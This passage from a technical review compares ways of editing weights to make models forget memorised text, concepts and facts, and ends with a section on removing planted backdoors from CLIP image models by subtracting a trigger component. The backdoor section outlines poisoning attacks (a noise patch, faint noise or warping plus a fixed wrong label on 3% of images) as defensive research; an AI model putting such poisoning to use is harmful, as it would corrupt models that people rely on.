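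The methods also do different kinds of damage. After the BalancedSubnet edit, the 7B model often responded to memorised prompts with "measure measure measure". It sometimes did this on ordinary prompts too, completing "The opposite of up is" with "down" and then a string of "measure". But on general text, its ranking of the ten most likely next tokens stayed closer to the original model's than after the other two edits (0.97 against 0.91 for both, where 1 means identical). BalancedSubnet probably does severe damage in a few places, while the other two edits shift predictions slightly in many places.

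### Different layers for each method

The near-tie is hard to interpret because the two methods edited different layers. The curvature edit changed layers 23 to 25, keeping 60% of the total curvature in two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. The singular-vector edit changed only layer 21, with a pruning ratio of 50% in the gate matrix and 0.5% in the other two. Because the layers were tuned separately for each method, the result depends on the choice of layers as well as on how each method splits the weights.

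Merullo and colleagues also compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate different groups of directions, which may help explain why singular vectors performed comparably. In layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the curvature directions 23% more strongly, ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly, and the groups in between ranked in order of curvature. Singular vectors showed no such order. They separated the two kinds of text strongly only in the last layer and, in the gate matrix alone, around layer 20. The best singular-vector edit made its largest cut in the gate matrix of layer 21, so tuning may have found one of the few places where singular vectors work well.

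The comparison on an image classifier is cleaner because both edits changed the same two layers, the first and the last. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier, which has 86 million weights, on a large set of photographs, 10% of which had random labels. The classifier gave the false label for 81.6% of the randomly labeled photographs before editing and 3.5% after either edit. It gave the true label for 10.5% of them before editing, 66.5% after the curvature edit, and 58.9% after the singular-vector edit.

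Curvature was clearly a better way to split these weights than singular vectors. With equal forgetting and the same layers edited, accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with curvature and to 67.8% with singular vectors. A classifier trained without false labels reached 77.2%, so the curvature edit recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to the false labels.

### The loss of arithmetic and rare facts

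The curvature edit also made the 7B model much worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, which the modest rise in perplexity didn't reveal.

| Task | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
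| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% |

In one school maths problem, three towns have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model gave exactly the same reasoning as the original but put the total at 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell much less on tasks that depend on logic alone, and on one set of true-or-false expressions it rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic may have suffered because the model had memorised many sums, or because exact calculation needs directions that little other text uses. In both cases the average curvature would be low.

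Accuracy on facts fell most for the rarer kinds. It fell by 78% relative to the original model for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by only a few points for common kinds, such as a country's largest city.

A simple model by Bernstein and colleagues suggests how an edit aimed at memorised examples can also delete weak but useful knowledge. In this model, each input has r informative features and d random numbers that act as a barcode for it. If some of the n training labels are wrong, a linear model fits them partly by putting weight on the barcodes. Deleting those weights reduces the expected squared error on new data by d/(n − r − d − 1) times the variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 100 barcode numbers, the reduction is 100/889, or about 0.11, times that variance.

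In a real network nobody knows which directions are barcodes, so the edit has to choose directions by strength. In the simple model, where each barcode number has a variance of 1, an informative feature can't be distinguished from the barcodes by strength if its variance is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is about 1.32 for the same values of d, n and r. Deleting the weakest directions also deletes part of any useful feature below that threshold. The same may happen to rare facts in a language model, though Bernstein and colleagues studied only image classifiers and small transformers trained on an artificial task.

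Merullo and colleagues don't report these benchmarks for the singular-vector edit. The near-tie therefore applies only to recitation and general text, and singular vectors could have done much better or worse on arithmetic. The curvature edit is also poorly suited to removing a single skill. It ranks parts by their average importance across all text, so an editor can't direct it at one passage or one language. Bernstein and colleagues state that this type of edit doesn't support the fine-grained deletion that unlearning requires.

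### Singular vectors of gradients and activations

Singular vectors can be specific to a target if they are computed from data about that target instead of from the weights. *SEMU* (2025) computes them from the gradient of a loss on the target data. It keeps the r strongest read and write directions, V and U, and changes each weight matrix from W to W + URVᵀ. It trains only R, an r × r matrix, usually on wrong labels for the target data. This resembles a LoRA with fixed directions and typically involves about 1% of the network's weights or fewer.

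The results depend heavily on what the network has to forget. On a classifier for ten kinds of object, *SEMU* made the network misclassify 99.83% of the images in one class, while accuracy on new images of the other classes stayed at 92.26%, close to the 92.47% of a network retrained without that class. It barely worked when the network had to forget a random tenth of the images from a set with 100 classes. A network retrained without those images misclassified 26.47% of them, while the edited network misclassified only 2.53%. *SEMU* emphasises that the edited network's accuracy on new images was within 0.01 points of the retrained network's, but a method that changes almost nothing can score well on that measure.

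Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, retested *SEMU* as a baseline for their own method. After they used SEMU to make a network forget a random tenth of the images in the ten-class set, the network still classified all of those images correctly, while a network retrained without them classified 94.57% correctly. On a harder set with 200 classes, accuracy fell to about 6% on removed, retained and new images. This drop looks like a failure of tuning as much as of the idea, since a weaker edit would presumably have left the network working.

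Bai and colleagues use singular vectors more cautiously. At each fine-tuning step, they compute a single gradient for forgetting and retaining combined, then discard its weakest singular components (30% by default). They show that a component can be weak because the forgetting and retaining gradients point in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so progress on one goal harms the other.

Adding this step to SalUn, a method that fine-tunes only the weights with the largest gradients, reduced the average gap to a retrained network over four measures from 7.40 to 5.35 points on the 200-class set. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights, adding the step to two other fine-tuning methods improved the combined score for forgetting and retention in five of six comparisons.

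*RepSelect* (2026) does nearly the reverse for language models, suppressing the strongest singular directions of a gradient. It works better when the gradient comes from retained data. The strongest directions are then the ones retained text depends on most, so an unlearning update should avoid them. Bai and colleagues' gradient also contains the forgetting signal, so its strongest parts can be the most useful. Anyone using singular vectors as a baseline therefore has to specify which matrix they come from and which end of the ranking to remove.

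The simplest of these methods, from *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* (2026), involves no training. It runs the network on target examples, collects the activations entering a layer, and finds their strongest singular directions, U. It then replaces the layer's weight matrix W with W − WUUᵀ, so that the part of the input along those directions no longer affects the matrix's output. With a single direction, this is the directional ablation described earlier for sparse autoencoders, except that the direction comes from a few examples instead of a trained collection of features.

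In a classifier with 100 classes, an edit using one example image made the network misclassify 87% of the target class. Using all 450 images and a single direction raised this to 99.6%, and the edit took about a fifth of a second. Accuracy on new images was 75.5%. In a different network trained on the same images, the method caused 98.2% of the target class to be misclassified, compared with 81.9% for SalUn, which took about two minutes.

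However, SalUn matched a retrained network more closely on two easier sets of images. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* also acknowledges that the competing methods were at a disadvantage because they had to use the same settings for every class.

Forgetting a random tenth of the images was again much harder. In this case the removed and retained images share the strongest directions, so the method deletes directions with small singular values instead. The edited network misclassified only 1.5% of the removed images, while a network retrained without them misclassified 5.2%. SalUn came closer to the retrained network overall.

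This contrast suggests that a simple projection may be hard to beat when the target examples share a strong direction that rarely appears in other data, as text in one language might. Nobody has reported testing this baseline in the German experiment on the four-layer model, though it would be easy to run. An editor could collect activations from a few German tokens, delete their strongest direction in the same matrix, and measure the loss on German, French and Italian.

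## Do chosen components beat single neurons or randomly chosen parts?

In the few available tests, deleting chosen parts worked better than deleting random ones when no training followed. If training follows, random parts can do just as well, because training can suppress a skill from many places in a network. It is unknown whether subcomponents beat single neurons, since a literature search found no experiment that deleted both on the same task. However, researchers have compared neuron edits with weight components found by subtracting two models, and the neurons did better than one might expect, given that a neuron often serves several skills.

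### Deleting whole neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which deletes neurons without any training. It is a version of the neuron baseline described earlier, and its score for each neuron is:

score = average size of activation on target data ÷ (average size on retained data + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while a neuron that averages 2 on both kinds of text scores only about 1. The method deletes the highest-scoring neurons by setting their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other neurons sometimes take over a deleted neuron's function.

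They used this to remove coding ability from several families of language model. In the largest OPT model they tested, which has 6.7 billion weights, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. When perplexity on general text had doubled, perplexity on code was 64 times its original value, so cross-entropy had risen by 0.7 nats on general text and 4.2 on code. The deletions were clearly selective, but 0.7 nats is several times the limit that most researchers set for side effects.

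The method also worked in reverse. When Pochinkov and Schoots scored neurons so as to keep code and remove everything else, the model's performance fell more on general text than on code. This is evidence against the possibility that code is simply more fragile than other text, so that any deletion would damage it first.

How well neurons separate two skills depends on the skills and the model. Separating Python from other code was harder than separating code from general text. The next table shows the largest gap at any stage of pruning between accuracy lost on code and accuracy lost on general text, in percentage points.

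| Model | Feed-forward neurons deleted | Attention neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 1.3 billion weights | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Galactica, 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia has the smallest gap for feed-forward neurons and is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random activations during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. If so, neurons would be a harder baseline to beat in models trained with dropout. They also used singular vectors to rewrite two of the matrices in each attention layer, hoping to separate features better than the original neurons did, but this made little difference.

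In one test by Pochinkov and Schoots, deleting neurons worked at least as well as subtracting a weight component. The subtraction method, task arithmetic, fine-tunes a model on unwanted text, such as toxic comments, and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. In an earlier experiment, it had cut the share of toxic comments written by GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons cut it from 3.5% to 0.3%. Both edits raised perplexity by 0.5, or about 0.03 nats of cross-entropy. The starting points differ because Pochinkov and Schoots quoted the earlier results instead of rerunning the edit. With 1,000 generated comments, the final figures amount to eight toxic comments for task arithmetic and three for neuron deletion.

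### Turning neurons down with a trained mask

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, find the neurons by training instead of by a fixed score. Their method, NeuMuter, multiplies the output of each feed-forward neuron by a mask between 0 and 1. It trains only the masks, with a loss that has three aims:

- Cross-entropy should rise on the passages that the model is to forget.
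- Predictions should stay the same on altered copies of those passages, in which a second language model has replaced the words.
- Few neurons should be masked.

The altered copies have similar grammar and context but lack the memorised wording. If a neuron is used for general language, masking it also changes predictions on the copies, which the loss penalises. The method therefore needs no other retained data.

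After training, NeuMuter resets all masks to 1 except the lowest, which cover about 1% of the feed-forward neurons. It leaves those masks at their trained values rather than setting them to 0, because many of the neurons also respond to unrelated text.

Hou and colleagues tested this by making three GPT-Neo models each forget 32 memorised 200-token passages. They applied each method until the models reproduced the passages no better than text they had never seen. The table shows perplexity on general text afterwards.

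| Edit | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons turned down by a trained mask | 39.2 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| Neurons chosen by gradients and set to zero | 200.9 | 246.4 | 341.2 |
| Fine-tuned change subtracted (task arithmetic) | 120.2 | 47.2 | 24.2 |

Task arithmetic did worse than the mask on all three models, by about 1 nat of cross-entropy on the middle one and 0.4 on the largest. This is evidence against one kind of weight component, though the mask had a penalty for side effects and task arithmetic had none. Fine-tuning could compete with the mask when the model was trained to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions, reaching 39.9 on the smallest model and 16.9 on the largest.

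The gap between the two neuron edits is harder to interpret. The edits differ in which neurons they turn down and by how much, so either difference could explain why the trained mask did so much less damage. Setting the mask's neurons to zero would have separated the two explanations. Hou and colleagues also don't compare the chosen neurons with random ones.

Many of the chosen neurons may have had little effect. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, the mask selected more neurons in the early layers than in the later ones, but turning down those in the first ten layers reduced accuracy on the memorised passages by only about 2%. Turning down those in the later layers as well reduced it by 55%. So a neuron's selection by a trained mask is weak evidence that it stores the text.

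NeuMuter is closer to the German edit described earlier than to plain deletion, because NeuMuter and the German edit both train only the scales of existing parts. BalancedSubnet does something similar with individual weights. Nobody seems to have trained neuron scales in the German experiment, though that would be a natural baseline.

### Editing only part of a neuron

If a neuron serves two skills, an editor can try to split it. Suppose its value vector, the pattern it adds to the layer's output, is three parts "wizards" and two parts "boarding schools". To remove the model's knowledge of Harry Potter, the editor could change only the "wizards" part.

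*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PISCES, which uses sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of feed-forward layers. Because each output is a weighted sum of value vectors, the same autoencoder can express a single value vector as a sum of features. The edit has three steps.

First, they look for features that promote or suppress words related to the concept. For Greek culture, they select a feature linked to "Greek", "Greeks" and "Greece", and reject one that mixes "Greece" with "Italians" and "Americans". Second, they find the neurons whose value vectors strongly contain one of the selected features. Third, they change the amount of that feature in each vector and put the edited vector back into the model.

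PISCES does more than delete the feature. If the strongest neuron contains 2 units of the feature, PISCES sets the amount in every selected neuron to between −8 and −100 units, depending on which strength works best. (The sign is reversed for a feature that suppresses the concept.) Like the inverted German subcomponent, the edited neurons then suppress the concept, whereas deletion would only stop them from supporting it.

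For a single feature, the intended change to the weights is a rank-one matrix. Its output is the feature's direction scaled by a weighted sum of the selected neurons' activations. Changing a subcomponent's scale has the same form, but here the direction comes from an analysis of activations. Rebuilding the vectors introduces small errors, so PISCES doesn't edit every neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed 11 concepts from two models and tried 100 settings for each method. They compared PISCES with RMU, ELM (which trains a LoRA) and two methods that rewrite individual facts in the weights, including MEMIT. The scores below are percentages of the original model's performance. "Similar topics" are subjects close to the target, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target is Harry Potter.

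| Model | Edit | Target concept | Similar topics | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 |

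On Gemma, PISCES removed slightly more than ELM with far less damage to similar topics. On Llama, its lead over RMU was less than one percentage point on every measure in the table, well within the margin of error for the first two measures. PISCES and RMU differed more when Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained the edited models on text about the concept that didn't contain the test answers. Llama then regained 65% of its original accuracy after PISCES and 93% after RMU.

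PISCES worked best on concepts for which the autoencoder had clear, dedicated features, such as golf and baseball. It worked less well on uranium, for which it found no such features. Removing concepts that required editing many features also tended to damage general knowledge more.

PISCES beat several coarser edits, but none of them deleted whole neurons. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PISCES improves on pruning concept-related neurons, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes as often brittle. The survey presents PISCES as a remedy, and that may well be right. The obvious control would be to delete the same neurons outright. Reversing random features in those neurons would show whether the choice of feature matters or whether any large change to them would have the same effect.

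### Retraining a random tenth of the neurons

In localised unlearning, researchers first identify the weights that seem to hold unwanted knowledge and then fine-tune only those. Lee and colleagues tested whether the first step helps. They tried to make two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, forget a tenth of a standard set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

Three existing localisation methods each scored the value vectors by relevance to those questions. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the top 10% with NPO, leaving the other weights fixed, and did the same with a random 10%.

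Random choice beat all three methods on both models. On a score for the whole trade-off curve between forgetting and retention, it reached 0.529 on the Llama model, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 on OLMo, compared with 0.508 to 0.542. It also came first on both models when they kept 95% of their original general usefulness.

The localisation methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues set up a case where the right ones were known. They taught a model the unwanted facts by training only a random 10% of its value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by training either those vectors or a different random 10%.

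Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. The gap between the true and random locations was not statistically significant (all p > 0.3) in any of 16 comparisons across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. With NPO on Llama, for instance, the random location scored 0.625 and the true one 0.619.

One possible explanation was that the training used only the model's final answers, so nothing pushed the right vectors back to their old values. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model on a more direct target, the output of every feed-forward layer in a model that had never learned the facts. Training the random vectors came about as close to this target as training the right ones.

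These results are limited because the facts were planted in a fixed set of value vectors, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights. Lee and colleagues also excluded unlearning methods that use retained data, which are common in practice. But if knowing the exact location doesn't help, better ways to find it are unlikely to help this kind of fine-tuning much.

### Why training works in the wrong place

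A layer with two neurons shows how this can happen. On the target input, both neurons have an activation of 1. Neuron 1 writes (3, 0), where the first number measures support for the unwanted answer. Neuron 2 writes (0, 1), which other tasks need. A second input activates only neuron 2.

| Edit | Output on target input | Output on the other input |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Delete neuron 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
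| Delete neuron 2 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Train neuron 2 to write (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−3, 1) |

Deleting neuron 2 doesn't weaken the unwanted answer, and it damages something else. Training neuron 2 removes the answer as completely as deleting neuron 1 does, by adding a signal that cancels it. This works even though neuron 2 had nothing to do with the skill, because it was active when the network produced the answer.

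The correction in this example has a side effect on the other input, but that effect can be tiny in a large layer, where the correction is spread across many neurons. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen neurons are active on the target input, each with an activation of 1. If training lowers the first number that each one adds to the output by 0.003, the total falls by 3. For an input that activates only 20 of those neurons, the total falls by 0.06.

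More generally, let a and b be the activations of the chosen neurons on the target input and on some other input. The smallest correction that removes an output t on the target input also removes t(a·b)/(a·a) on the other input. This fraction depends on how much the two inputs overlap in the chosen neurons, not on which neurons stored the skill. Choosing neurons with little overlap can still reduce side effects, but a random tenth of a large model already contains tens of thousands of neurons to spread the correction over.

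### When the informed choice won

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which region of the network to train. A random region did much worse than an informed choice of the same size.

Guo and colleagues preferred to target the layers that look up facts. To find these for athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's activations. The classifiers improved rapidly from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, so the researchers chose the feed-forward parts of those layers. Causal tracing and attribution patching instead select parts by their effect on the final answer. These are often in later layers, which turn a fact the model has already looked up into an answer.

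In one test, each region was trained to make the model forget which athletes play basketball while preserving its knowledge of other sports facts and its performance on general text. The model was then asked about the same athletes in a multiple-choice format that hadn't appeared in training.

| Region trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | General exam |
|---|---|---|---|
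| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Training the fact-lookup layers gave the best result, mainly when the prompt format changed. On the original prompt, training the whole model or all its feed-forward layers worked just as well. This fits the idea that a model looks up a fact in one place and can use it in several ways. Training the later layers can block one route to the answer while leaving others open.

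The random region's failure is limited evidence against choosing parts at random, because its learning rate was not tuned separately. Guo and colleagues searched for good learning rates for three regions (fact lookup, causal tracing and the whole model) and gave the random region the settings chosen for causal tracing. With those settings, the model still gave the right answer 95.2% of the time on the prompt used in training, so the edit had barely begun to work. The random region might have done better with its own search. On multiple choice, training the whole model, which requires no localisation, came within nine percentage points of training the fact-lookup layers.

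The fact-lookup layers had a larger lead in a second task, replacing the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. After these layers were edited, the model gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than after any other edit. But when the researchers edited other kinds of facts in four batches, editing a random region generalised better to paraphrased prompts. The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the forgotten athletes. Models edited in the parts chosen by causal tracing then recovered up to 63% of the facts about the other half. Models edited in the fact-lookup layers recovered about 20%, and those edited in random regions recovered close to that.

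Two differences may explain why these results disagree with those of Lee and colleagues. First, the fact-lookup region consists of whole early layers, and changing these alters what every later layer receives. Lee and colleagues scattered both the true and the random vectors across the whole model, so neither set had this advantage. Depth in the network may therefore matter more than the exact neurons chosen. Second, Lee and colleagues didn't switch to multiple choice, where Guo and colleagues found the biggest gaps.

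### Deletion with nothing trained afterwards

These results don't show that random deletion works. In the two-neuron example, deleting the wrong neuron left the unwanted answer in place, because a deletion can't add a signal to cancel it. In the experiments by Kum and Shi described earlier, random deletions had less effect than chosen ones.

Guo and colleagues also ran a test closer to deletion, in which they trained a mask that set some individual weights to zero and left the others unchanged. With equal numbers of zeroed weights, removal from the fact-lookup layers again carried over best to multiple-choice questions about athletes. Causal tracing and attribution patching needed fewer zeroed weights to stop the model answering in the original format. The researchers examined masks that zeroed about 6 million weights for five choices of region, none of them random.

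Even so, a trained mask has far more freedom than a fixed deletion. The fact-lookup layers contain over a billion weights, so training can search a huge number of combinations for one that happens to suppress the answer. A random region is likely to do better when the edit has more freedom. It should do worst when an editor deletes whole parts by a fixed rule, better when training sets a scale for each part, and best when training can change every weight.

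Plain deletion is therefore a more demanding test of where a skill is located than fine-tuning. If deleting a few subcomponents removes the skill without any training, those subcomponents must have contributed to it. Removing the skill by fine-tuning the same subcomponents wouldn't support that conclusion.

### The missing test of subcomponents

The direct test would compare the effects of deleting chosen subcomponents, neurons and random subcomponents from the same model. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed would be convenient because it has 12,288 feed-forward neurons, not far from the 9,972 subcomponents in use, so neither method would have many more parts to choose from. CSS would be a suitable skill to remove, because Vigouroux and Sharkey have shown that some subcomponents affect it selectively.

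Components and single neurons should be scored the same way. An experimenter could delete each one alone and divide the resulting KL divergence on CSS by the divergence on general text, with a small constant added to the denominator. This takes about 22,000 short runs of a very small model. The experimenter would then rank each kind by score, delete the top one, two, four, eight and so on from each list without any further training, and plot the damage to new CSS files against the damage to HTML, JavaScript, Python and English separately.

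The random subcomponents should come from the same matrices as the chosen ones, have similar sizes, and be active on CSS about as often. Testing a group from the middle of the ranking would also help. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses both middle-ranked and random directions as controls in a related test on activations. If damage to CSS fell steadily from the top group to the middle one, that would support the whole ranking, not just its first few entries.

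Subcomponents also exist in attention layers, where this neuron baseline has no counterpart. This could skew the comparison, so one version of the test should use only feed-forward subcomponents. Results could also vary between decompositions, so the experimenter should repeat the test on several.

A second round could train one scale per part, as the German edit and NeuMuter do, to see whether the ranking changes. Subcomponents might work better than neurons when the parts are deleted, but only equally well when the scales are trained. In that case, the decomposition would still have separated the skill better, but someone who only wanted to remove CSS wouldn't need the decomposition.

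## Can a backdoor be removed by subtracting a weight component?

Subtracting a weight component has removed backdoors from image models almost completely, with a small loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the component came from fine-tuning, and fine-tuning the model directly to suppress the backdoor worked about as well if it stopped early enough.

A planted backdoor is a useful test because we know what removing it should do. The model should treat an input with the trigger just as it treats the same input without it, whereas nobody can say exactly how a model should handle German text after its German is removed. The experimenter can also make unlimited target data by adding the trigger to ordinary inputs. We still don't know where the backdoor is in the weights, because fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples can change every weight it trains.

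### The trigger component

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the subtraction method that made GPT-2 Large less toxic in the earlier comparison with neuron deletion. The method subtracts a weight change called a task vector.

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, adapted this to backdoors in a method called TBAR. It starts from the backdoored weights, θ_b. The owner fine-tunes the model further on images that contain the trigger and have the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor and gives new weights, θ_b+t. The difference is the trigger component, τ, and the owner subtracts a scaled copy of it from the backdoored weights:

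τ = θ_b+t − θ_b

θ_clean = θ_b − ατ

The owner chooses the scale α by trying a range of values on a small validation set. Suppose the attack moved the weights 10 units in some direction and the extra fine-tuning moved them 2 units further. Subtracting the component once removes 2 units, so α must be 5 to remove all 10. If the extra fine-tuning also moved the weights 0.5 units in a direction that ordinary images depend on, scaling by 5 increases that error to 2.5 units.

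Abdelraheem and colleagues experimented on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They trained its image half on three datasets after adding a trigger and a fixed wrong label, such as "orange", to 3% of the images. The trigger was a small patch of noise (an attack called BadNet), faint noise over the whole image (Blended) or slight warping (WaNet). They computed each trigger component from 2,000 triggered images.

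| Dataset | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | Patch | 91.4% | 1.3% | 74.4% | 70.7% |
| SUN397 | Faint noise | 99.9% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
| SUN397 | Warp | 99.6% | 0.0% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR100 (objects) | Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR100 | Faint noise | 100.0% | 0.2% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
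| CIFAR100 | Warp | 99.7% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Patch | 93.6% | 2.0% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | Faint noise | 99.9% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet | Warp | 99.9% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 65.8% |

The models kept between 95% and 99% of their clean accuracy. That sounds better than it is, because CLIP could already classify many of these images before the fine-tuning that planted the backdoor. On ImageNet, this fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 67.2% in the model with the patch trigger, and subtracting the component took away 44% of that gain. (For the warp on CIFAR100 the loss was only 4% of the gain.)

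The result depends little on the exact scale, α, and more on the type of network. With the warp trigger, setting α 10% below its best value left attack success at about 0.1% or less on all three datasets. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional version of CLIP's image encoder, removing the patch backdoor lowered clean accuracy on SUN397 by 9.5 points.

### Compared with fine-tuning the backdoor away

In a second experiment, Abdelraheem and colleagues planted backdoors in the whole of CLIP, using 500,000 captioned images and "banana" as the attacker's label. They computed the trigger component from 1,500 triggered pairs and compared subtraction with two kinds of defensive fine-tuning.

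One kind of method trains the model only on clean data, here 100,000 pairs, in the hope that it will forget the backdoor. CleanCLIP, a method of this kind, also trains the model to represent altered copies of the same image or caption similarly. The other kind is gradient ascent, which pushes the model away from the attacker's label, here using the same 1,500 triggered pairs.

Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then clean accuracy on ImageNet, both in per cent, for the smaller of two CLIP models.

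| Defence | Patch | Faint noise | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 / 61.7 | 99.7 / 61.4 | 93.1 / 61.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning on clean pairs | 13.7 / 51.4 | 2.0 / 51.8 | 0.1 / 51.6 |
| CleanCLIP | 4.1 / 51.4 | 0.1 / 51.0 | 0.0 / 51.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 8.0 / 59.9 | 0.0 / 59.9 | 0.0 / 58.7 |
| Trigger component subtracted | 0.4 / 59.3 | 0.1 / 60.5 | 0.1 / 60.1 |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 8.3 / 60.4 | 76.4 / 56.9 | 35.7 / 60.2 |
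| Component subtracted, reconstructed trigger | 0.3 / 60.3 | 0.9 / 55.6 | 0.6 / 56.9 |

Fine-tuning on clean data did much more damage than subtraction. It also reduced accuracy on images unrelated to the test. In the model with the patch trigger, CleanCLIP cut accuracy on CIFAR100 from 63.8% to 48.4%, while subtraction left it at 63.9%. The comparison is uneven, though, because the clean-data methods didn't need to know the trigger. They also ran at ten times the learning rate used for the trigger component, which may explain some of the damage.

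The original CLIP model beats every defence in the table, with an accuracy of 63.3% and an attack success rate of zero. These defences are therefore useful only to someone who can't get the original weights or who needs something else that the fine-tuning added.

Gradient ascent is the closer competitor to subtraction. On the larger CLIP model, it reduced the success rate of all four attacks tested to 0.02% or less, compared with 0.14% to 0.19% for subtraction, and the two methods' clean accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The fourth attack, BadCLIP, uses a patch optimised against CLIP and still succeeded 73.6% of the time after CleanCLIP was applied.

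The two methods perform so similarly because they are equivalent when the trigger component comes from one step of plain gradient descent. Let g be the gradient of the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label. One descent step with learning rate η gives θ_b+t = θ_b − ηg, so the trigger component is −ηg. Subtracting α times this component from θ_b gives θ_b + αηg, which is one step of gradient ascent with learning rate αη.

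Over many steps, gradient ascent and subtracting the weight change from gradient descent give different results. The backdoor already works, so the loss on triggered images is close to zero and further descent changes the weights less and less. Ascent increases a loss that has no upper limit, so its steps can keep growing and damage the network's other abilities. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two passes of gradient ascent through the data could match subtraction, but more passes often caused accuracy on clean images to collapse. Subtraction is easier to control because its direction is fixed before anyone chooses how far to move the weights.

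The experiment therefore compares two ways of using fine-tuning. It doesn't show how either would compare with subtracting a component found by decomposing the backdoored weights.

### When nobody knows the trigger

The owner of a backdoored model usually has no examples containing the trigger, so Abdelraheem and colleagues used DECREE, an existing method that searches for the smallest pattern that makes different images look alike to the model. They added this pattern to clean images, assumed that the label the model then predicted was the attacker's, and computed a trigger component from the altered images and that label.

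The reconstructed trigger only approximates the real one, so the researchers kept increasing α for about ten steps after the reconstructed trigger stopped working, unless clean accuracy fell too far. On the smaller model, this reduced the real trigger's success rate to below 1% in the three attacks in the table, while gradient ascent left two of the backdoors largely or partly working. On the larger model, the patch trigger still worked 15.3% of the time after subtraction.

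The method fails when the trigger reconstruction fails. DECREE can't detect BadCLIP. For a trigger made of faint stripes, the reconstructed pattern made the model predict "television", but it had the same effect on the original CLIP model. The researchers identified "banana" as the target label by checking which label's score had changed most between the two models, which an owner can only do if they already have the original weights.

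A trigger component can also work on a different model with the same type of trigger. Components computed on ImageNet reduced attack success to about 0.5% or less in the CIFAR100 models. On SUN397, where the attacker's label was "river" instead of "orange", they reduced it to between 1% and 5%. This suggests that the component captures how the model responds to the trigger and not just one wrong answer. However, subtracting the component could also greatly reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 74.8% to 62.9% with faint noise on SUN397, barely above the 61.5% that CLIP scored before any fine-tuning.

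### Would a random component have worked?

Abdelraheem and colleagues did not include a random control, but Ilharco and colleagues did in their original experiments. They subtracted task vectors from CLIP to remove its ability to do eight image tasks, such as recognising car models, and compared the results with those from subtracting a random vector that matched the task vector's size in each layer.

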